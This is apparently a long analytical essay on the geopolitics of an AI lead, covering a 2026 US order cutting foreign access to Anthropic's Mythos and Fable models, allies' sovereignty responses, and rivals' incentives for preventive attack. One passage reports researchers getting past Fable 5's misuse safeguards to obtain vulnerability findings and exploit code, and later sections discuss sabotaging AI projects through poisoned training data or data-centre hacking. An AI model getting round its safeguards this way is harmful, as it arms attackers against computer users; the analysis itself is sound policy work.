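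Anthropic's paper is the fullest case for trying to extend the lead. It argues that an AI frontier led by the Chinese Communist Party would make repression easier and more thorough, because surveillance would need fewer people. It also argues that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. A lead of 12 to 24 months, in its view, would give democracies time to set rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China. Critics consider its claims overconfident, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the controls it recommends.

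Its evidence on compute is good, and the widening gap since the summer fits its prediction that chips would eventually make the difference. The claim that "democracies" would hold the lead is more doubtful, because most of the compute is in the United States, which threatened several other democracies in 2025 and 2026. An American lead would serve the whole group only if Washington chose to use it that way.

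### What other states could gain

AI could give other states good reasons to welcome a leader. Some of its products are public goods, which benefit everyone and are hard to withhold from anyone. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and the company put the system's predictions online for any scientist to use. Future systems might design medicines, and the systems' owners could either publish the formulas or patent them.

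Computer security is the clearest example so far of how whoever holds an AI lead decides whether others benefit from it. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. That makes the browser safer for everyone who uses it, including people in China. But only Anthropic and its chosen partners had the model, and a government with a similar one could keep the flaws it found secret and use them to break into other countries' computers.

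Some benefits also leave the leader more control than others. It can cut off a model that runs in an American data centre, but it can't take back a published protein structure or a repaired browser. Access to the model gives other states a self-interested reason to cooperate while it lasts. A published discovery gives the leader no such hold over them, so publishing is closer to what Ikenberry means by restraint. Publishing may earn goodwill, but nobody knows how often that goodwill becomes a belief that the leader ought to lead.

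Drexel's precedent is "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's offer in 1953 to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look responsible and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad. Drexel thinks nuclear diplomacy did more to win the Cold War than nuclear superiority did. The precedent is less encouraging because Eisenhower made his offer four years after the first Soviet test. In 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to develop them. A single case proves little, but this one fits Ikenberry's reasoning that a leader who expects to stay far ahead has less reason to make concessions.

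A leader could also let others help write the rules. Sullivan and Feldman expect a unipolar AI moment to make many countries uneasy about whether Washington would lead responsibly, and they think winning trust would be far harder now than it was in 1945. They suggest giving allies secure access to the best systems and slowing development so that safety work can keep up. CNAS recommends that the United States avoid unnecessarily constraining other countries' choices. Anthropic's favourable scenario gives countries outside the leading coalition less say. Democracies set the norms and most of the world adopts American AI, but those outside countries appear mainly as customers.

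Anthropic expects a commanding lead to make the United States and its allies more attractive partners, which would enlarge their coalition and in turn strengthen the lead. This resembles Wohlforth's suggestion that obvious dominance makes leadership easier to accept, and the recent surveys of foreign opinion count against both. The cycle could also reverse. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners may mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. The companies would then earn less abroad and have less to spend on compute, where the American lead is greatest.

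## How do allies respond when the leader withholds its AI?

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from Anthropic's two most capable AI models. It had restricted exports of AI chips before, but had never cut off access to a commercial model that people abroad were already using.

The dispute began in April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The model had found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of expert testing. Within weeks, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the White House blocked a plan to expand the group to 120, citing national security and limited computing power. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. In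 Singapore, a minister told parliament on 5 May not to assume that the country would always get new models early. Anthropic eventually admitted more users, and Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) counts 200 institutions in 15 countries.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was open to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users'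 nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

The European Union lost access to Mythos 5 just after obtaining it. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic in early June to give its cybersecurity agency access.

The Commerce Department left allies out when it first eased its controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, all of them American. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The department kept the right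 to reimpose the restrictions.

### The security argument

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use its models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

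There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, since a government can restore access later but can't undo an attack. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. If those safeguards failed, anyone with a subscription might have a tool that could break into computers better than almost any human expert.

The particular bypass turned out to be less alarming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including a small one, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but outside experts had reached much the same view. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and by 16 June nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios'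 *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools away from the people who defend computer systems.

The order was also much broader than the stated danger. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the fear of foreign spies had a factual basis but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards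 before the release, reportedly lost access, as did other bodies in countries that share intelligence with Washington (Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*).

On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year but not OpenAI, so this suggests that the security worry was genuine. Without the OpenAI request, allies could have read the order as part of the administration's feud with Anthropic.

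### Words, and then money

Allied politicians reacted within days. On 14 June Canada's Mark Carney said "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The next day, Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, had said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off. In France and the Netherlands, both centrists and the far right called for independence, according to Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*.

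Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, was calmer. He called the controls "teething problems", though he also wanted Australia to "build some agency" in AI.

Most of these politicians wanted some form of AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to run or build AI that no foreign government can switch off. France was the quickest to act. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from Mistral, a French company. He added that ChapsVision, another French firm, would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that it had renewed its contract in late 2025 and that the deal remained in effect, Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

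Four companies, including the telecoms firm Bell and the AI developer Cohere, announced on 19 June that they would build AI infrastructure in Canada (Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026)). Cohere also reported a "huge" number of enquiries from potential customers.

Given the timing, the American order probably caused little of this. Four companies are unlikely to have negotiated their deal in a week. Shortly before the order, Canada had published a national AI strategy promising more choice of AI tools, and Mistral was already in talks that would nearly double its valuation to €20 billion. The largest programme, the EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, dates from 3 June.

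That package aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. The Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Under the proposed rules, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Even if all the money arrives, it will average about $49 billion a year, while American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025 (Chicago Policy Review, *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, 2026).

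### The second half of the year

Allies also moved closer to the United States. In the last full week of June, while they still had no access to Mythos 5, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). On 1 July a Commission spokesperson said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, but insisted that European law was not up for negotiation.

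The order conflicted with the administration's own AI strategy of July 2025, which aimed to spread American AI around the world, and with its programme to export everything from chips to finished applications. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026), a former acting commerce secretary, says the administration has badly damaged this strategy. He counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries and expects the order to add to the distrust behind many of them.

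Washington continued to intervene in access to AI models instead of leaving it to the companies. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about how companies could join this "trusted partner" programme. By October the government had still not published its rules for reviewing new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders could not tell whether the rules prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that wanted to bargain for access therefore didn't know what the rules were.

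In November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other nine as Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Japan had already joined Pax Silica, so it was helping Washington guard a technology that Washington had recently withheld from it.

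Canada and the main EU countries, which are missing from that list, were building links with each other. Canada and Germany promoted a joint AI alliance in September, according to *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026). In December European countries agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a public-private laboratory for frontier models that should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its initial funding is over €1 billion (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*), an amount that American AI companies raised every day and a half in 2025.

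### Build, borrow or buy

A middle power that wants good AI can build its own models, run ones that others have published, or buy access to American ones.

| Choice | Cost | Quality | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Over $1 billion to train one frontier model by 2027 | Behind the best American and Chinese models so far | Foreign suppliers of chips |
| Run Chinese open-weight models | In April, DeepSeek V4 cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7 | About eight months behind in April | Nobody, once downloaded, but the developer can withhold the next one |
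| Buy American access | Market price, plus whatever Washington asks in return | The best available, perhaps late or restricted | Washington |

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney, which gives the training figure, points out that France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have together spent billions without producing a model to match the leaders. The European lab's initial budget would pay for roughly one attempt, and staying at the frontier means paying again for every new generation of models. Countries could share the bill, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. But because the United States has most of the world's AI compute, even a large pool would start far behind.

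Allies could also settle for less capable models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop small, efficient models and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. Her argument was stronger in June than in December, because the best American models had pulled well ahead by then.

Open-weight models offer the best protection against a sudden cut-off, because a government can keep a copy on its own computers. They were already popular before the order. ORF Middle East reports that by April 2026 Chinese models handled over 45 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. Their users can't inspect the training data, though, so hidden flaws or biases may remain. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their best work, and Washington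 might penalise countries that rely on Chinese models. The price advantage had largely disappeared by December.

Buying American gets a country the best models but leaves it exposed to another order like the one in June. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much damage a cut-off would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American model is worth 100 a year to a country and a home-grown one 70. A cut-off would wipe out the 100 and do another 500 of damage to hospitals and banks that rely on the model. The home-grown model is then the better choice if the chance of a cut-off is above 5 percent a year. If the country could instead use the American model and pay 5 a year to keep the home-grown one ready, it could switch at once and avoid the damage. That would be better than relying on the American model alone if the chance of a cut-off is above about 1 percent, and better than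 using only the home-grown model unless the chance is above 83 percent.

### Should allies bargain instead?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and middle powers, recommended something close to that mixture in April. His *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers need frontier AI but can't build it, because the American data centres they hope to match keep growing. He says they should sign long-term agreements with several suppliers, keep secure computers at home for military and intelligence work, and make sure a weaker developer such as Mistral survives somewhere among their allies. He had also written a report with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies.

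He worries that such a developer won't remain a cheap fallback. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on a national champion doesn't like to admit that the champion has failed, and may force its own offices and companies to use inferior products. France's decision to give its civil servants a Mistral tool could lead to this, or it could be a sensible way to maintain the fallback.

Leicht ranked the risks of importing AI, from rising prices to rationing when computing power runs short to a complete cut-off. He called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time. Washington imposed one about two months later, and within weeks the EU was asking for access again. The damage to credibility either takes more than 18 days to appear or is smaller than Leicht thought. If it is smaller, fear of it won't do much to deter the next cut-off.

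Lecornu drew the opposite lesson from June, saying that France could not depend on the goodwill of partners who could withdraw a model. The article published by the German Marshall Fund takes a position between these two. It argues that Europe can't achieve full independence and that aiming for it isn't practical. It predicts that Europe will gradually move its national security data to home-grown systems while business and industry stay on American ones.

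The United States Studies Centre still wants Australia to bargain. It proposes that trusted allies get priority access, or that the strongest models go only to security agencies and vetted organisations. In return, Australia could offer critical minerals, sites for data centres and help with safety testing. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries. Other allies have more to trade, such as the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But Chicago Policy Review warns that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to replace it at home.

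A useful bargain would have to include the American government. The EU's agreement with Anthropic was worthless within days because Washington wasn't a party to it. Chicago Policy Review suggests that allies ask Washington what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. Anyone who thinks dependence is unsafe will reply that a government able to override its own companies could also break its promises.

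### Power, legitimacy and three weeks

The material explanation would predict much of this. Allied governments could not make Washington reverse the order. The order ended after talks between American officials and an American company, and the conditions attached concerned only those two parties. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that the American AI industry needs, but allied governments publicly asked for access, and none is known to have threatened to withhold supplies. The best evidence for the material explanation is that Europeans joined Pax Silica during the shutdown, strengthening the supply chains behind American AI while they were shut out of its best products.

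The legitimacy explanation would predict that allies look for alternatives, but losing the models would give them reason to do so whether or not they respected Washington. Showing that legitimacy mattered would require signs that allies resented how Washington had acted, apart from the loss of the models. There are a few such signs. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that partners should take part in designing such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. But the European lab is meant to reduce dependence on Chinese providers as well as American ones, which suggests a general fear of relying on foreign AI.

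The differences between allies' responses are more informative, since the same order affected all of them. France and Canada, which have their own AI developers in Mistral and Cohere, put the most emphasis on alternatives. Australia, Britain and Japan have no comparable independent company and stayed closer to Washington. British politicians had complained as loudly as French ones, so a country's options seem to explain its behaviour better than how offended it was. Trust may also have mattered, because Canada had been quarrelling with Washington for more than a year.

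Eighteen days are too few to show whether allies will leave. Governments can't build data centres or replace their software in that time, and they had less reason to try once the models came back. The nearest precedent is the Snowden leaks of 2013. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, responded by calling for a "European internet", and European courts have since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Yet thirteen years after the leaks, the EU still relied on foreign countries for 70 percent of its cloud computing. The distrust lasted, but for most customers it didn't outweigh the convenience of American technology.

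## Would rivals resist a state that pulls far ahead in AI?

America's allies complained about the export order of June 2026 and then asked for the models back. China has less to gain from American goodwill, more to fear from an American lead, and the nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and skilled hackers to do more than complain. Timing would matter a lot, because rivals may be able to stop a lead while it is growing but not once it is decisive.

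### Before and after a lead becomes decisive

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies might use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia reason to fear for their security.

The calm after 1991 is a poor guide to how they would react. The United States became the only great power because its rival collapsed. It did not overtake a rival that could still act, so no government had to decide whether to stop it before it was too late. A country heading for a decisive lead in AI would first have to get through a period in which its rivals could see the lead coming and still do something about it. (This is the dangerous middle stretch of Fiammenghi's security curve.)

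Katzke and Futerman argue that any attack on a project to build superintelligence would have to come before the project succeeded. If rivals could still deter the leader afterwards, its advantage would not be decisive. If they couldn't, attacking would be hopeless, and they would have to seek the best terms they could get, as Wohlforth expects of states past the unipolar threshold. The argument is almost true by definition, but it means a rival that fears a decisive lead has reason to act early.

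The years after 1945 are a closer precedent than 1991. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was still a functioning great power. The Soviet Union spied on the American project rather than attacking, and tested its own bomb in 1949. A rival that expects to catch up soon has good reason to copy the leader instead of fighting it.

A rival that expects never to catch up may go to war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Karl Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI for good.

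### When would it pay to act?

Preventive action means using force or sabotage now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. As an invented example, suppose a rival has 40 units of security now and expects to have *x* once the leader is ahead. Acting has an even chance of keeping the rival at 40 instead of *x*, but uses up 15 units either way. On average, acting leaves the rival with half of 40 plus half of *x*, minus 15, or 5 + *x*/2. Waiting leaves it with *x*, so the rival gains by acting only if *x* is below 10.

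A rival that expects to be left with 5 will attack, because attacking is worth 7.5 on average, but one that believes the leader's promise to leave it with 20 will wait, because attacking is then worth only 15. The leader is equally strong in both cases, and both rivals care only about their own security, not whether the leader's position is rightful. They choose differently because they have different beliefs about the leader's intentions. A rival that is unsure whether the leader will keep its promise and leave it with 20, or break it and leave it with 5, should wait if it thinks the chance of the promise being kept is more than one in three.

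The result also depends on what kind of action the rival can take. If the rival gives up *c* to act and the action succeeds with probability *p*, the rival gains by acting when *x* is below 40 − *c*/*p*.

| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Rival acts if *x* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 15 | 50% | 10 |
| Open attack on well-protected data centres | 15 | 30% | Never acts |
| Sabotage that the leader can't trace | 2 | 20% | 30 |
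| Sabotage that the leader can trace and punish | 8 | 20% | Never acts |

The promise of 20 prevents the open attack but not the untraceable sabotage. Mueller makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a state has little reason not to try a cheap attack, even one that will probably fail. A leader's assurances may therefore do more to prevent war than to prevent hacking, unless the leader can also identify who is responsible.

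Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are right. He advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but notes that AI companies trying to attract investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

The leading state might also be the one to attack. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A Chinese official who read that recommendation would have reason to worry about an American attack as well as an American lead.

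### Threatening each other's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that tried to monopolize superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

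They argue that a rival would be in danger whether the project went badly or well, because the leader could either lose control of its AI, putting everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They believe the major powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. A rival could begin with spying and then have insiders tamper with the training data. If that was not enough, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at it. They think burying the data centre would not help much. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

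They don't expect this standoff to remain stable without effort. They want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities. Inspections could show which data centres run only ordinary services. Governments could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that both would remain vulnerable. They intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states a reason to develop ways of checking on one another.

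Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that a great power may consider preventive action and still let a rival acquire a weapon as dangerous as the nuclear bomb.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against missiles but weaker against sabotage, which might only have to spoil one important training run. But sabotage can go unnoticed, which weakens it as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. A developer that doesn't know it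 has been attacked may try again.

Mazarr also thinks there is no obvious point at which to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Evidence from 2026 supports both arguments, because estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models swung widely within months even though anyone could test those models. Spies would find an unreleased model harder to judge.

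Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The objection is strong, particularly if a government thinks it has only weeks to decide.

His alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up in AI and protecting their own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, whoever is ahead. But protection can alarm a rival. If China relies on being able to disable American data centres, it will think that fortifying them takes away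 its last chance to stop the United States. The most dangerous time might be while the defences are being built, because an attack would still work but soon wouldn't.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises the case for MAIM as starting from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Mazarr also doubts this claim. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country control over the others. If he is right, rivals will have less reason to attack and more time to adapt.

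### Would the racers endanger themselves?

Katzke and Futerman assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This is the usual reason for racing, and they argue that it also makes the race self-defeating. If superintelligence could overpower any army, rivals would have good reason to attack the project. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. To be decisive, the advance would have to be too fast for others to catch up, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would be as far ahead of their own country's institutions as of any foreign power, so an American project could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

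The paper considers three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which seems unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither country could slow down for safety without risking falling behind.

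They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would race if the other raced. These invented figures show what each combination of choices is worth to one of the two countries.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 8 | 3 |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the other will too. If racing is more dangerous, so that racing alone is worth only 4 and racing together only 1, a chance of about 14 percent is enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

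The argument depends on winning alone being worth less than mutual restraint. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the other side did. A government that expects dominance to bring overwhelming benefits, as the Trump administration did in its 2025 AI plan, won't see a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear alone would keep a country racing. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad for America. Its safest choice is then to build.

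Inspections would probably also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They think a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. They borrow this test from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. But in their own chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike, and inspectors would learn industrial and military secrets. The most capable models of 2026 came from companies with ordinary paying customers, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's description better.

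Rivals still have some room for agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and CNAS reports that they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

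### Would nuclear weapons still protect a rival?

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that an AI lead would put a nuclear-armed state at the mercy of the leading country. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have conquered a country like that unless another great power protected it. Now an invader would risk losing cities, however many more soldiers, tanks or warheads it had. Fearon compares earlier wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, which go to the side prepared to run the greater risk. A country defending its own survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to expand its influence.

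If he is right, a rival's security after falling behind would not drop to 5 in the earlier example, because its warheads would still deter an invasion. That weakens the case for attacking first. (Monteiro counts nuclear-armed states as major powers for the same reason.)

AI would remove this protection only if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly every weapon fired in reply. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, because AI could perhaps locate submarines by making the oceans "transparent", find every mobile missile launcher, or run a working missile defence.

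Fearon replies that a surprise attack would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could also respond cheaply by spreading decoys, sending orders using printed codes, or moving its missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, where no enemy could hunt them. If the leader built a better missile shield, the defender would have more reason to smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities. Fearon thinks only something like mind control would give an attacker real confidence. These are reasoned guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, but the argument is convincing because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive, so the attacker has to find them all.

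AI could still cause trouble by weakening nuclear deterrence slightly. If a surprise attack became more likely to succeed, the weaker country would probably build more warheads and change how it controls them, which Fearon expects to be expensive and perhaps dangerous. He doubts that a leader would launch a surprise attack in peacetime, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that its deterrent was about to fail.

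An AI lead would be decisive if it could completely remove the protection a rival gets from its nuclear weapons, but the rival would then have a strong reason to stop the leader beforehand. If some of that protection survived, the rival would have less to fear and the leader would gain less than advocates of racing hope. So the people most confident that an AI lead would bring dominance should also be the most worried about rivals acting to prevent it.

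Nuclear weapons don't protect everything a rival values, though. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help an army seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent. China could remain safe from invasion and still lose markets, allies and influence. Countries without nuclear weapons would have even less protection.

### Reasons to wait

A rival may also wait because it isn't sure it will lose. Suppose the rival in the earlier example will keep its 40 units if the American lead never becomes decisive and will have 5 if it does. The rival then gains from an open attack only if it is more than about 86 percent sure that the lead will become decisive. Few governments could be that sure about a technology in which the rankings change every few months.

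Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. In her chapter, she argues that states assume the worst when they can't see what a rival is doing, as the superpowers did in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She concludes that fast, visible progress towards AGI might be safer than slow progress in secret. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Uncertainty can give states a reason to wait if they doubt that a decisive lead will ever come, or to hurry if they don't know how much time is left.

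The harm a war would do is another reason for rivals to wait. The American AI industry is large and spread out, so crippling it with missiles would require a major attack on a nuclear-armed country. Mueller points out that wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, even though states have often been hostile to each other.

He also thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. This strategy fits what Chinese companies have done with distillation. An attack would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. But this creates a problem for Washington, because every measure that stops China from copying American models also removes a reason for China to leave the American industry alone. Katzke and Futerman describe the same bind, in which the lead won't last if spying works and an attack becomes more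 tempting if it doesn't.

According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest rather than a moment of profound disadvantage. In their view, using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this view could change, and the wide gap in late 2026 gives Beijing more reason for concern.

Many other countries would probably side with the winner, as European governments did in June by joining Pax Silica. They could hope for protection and access to the best AI. Mueller thinks reassurance and rewards would work better on them than on China, at least in the near term. A broad counter-alliance therefore looks unlikely.

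Wohlforth describes how free riding and local quarrels hold back coalitions, but sabotage doesn't require a coalition. One government with good hackers might be able to ruin a training run by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to fail if *any* rival finds it too threatening. Each rival might still prefer to let another take the risk, but the difficulty of forming a coalition, one of the main obstacles to resistance after 1991, would matter much less.

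### What players did in war games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that tested how people might react to news of a rival's progress. Participants advised the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

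Participants who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. All the participants were responding to the same scenario, so their advice depended largely on what they believed about the technology, as Mueller would expect.

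The game Intelligence Rising has players on both sides of an AI race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a study of earlier sessions, in which countries falling behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

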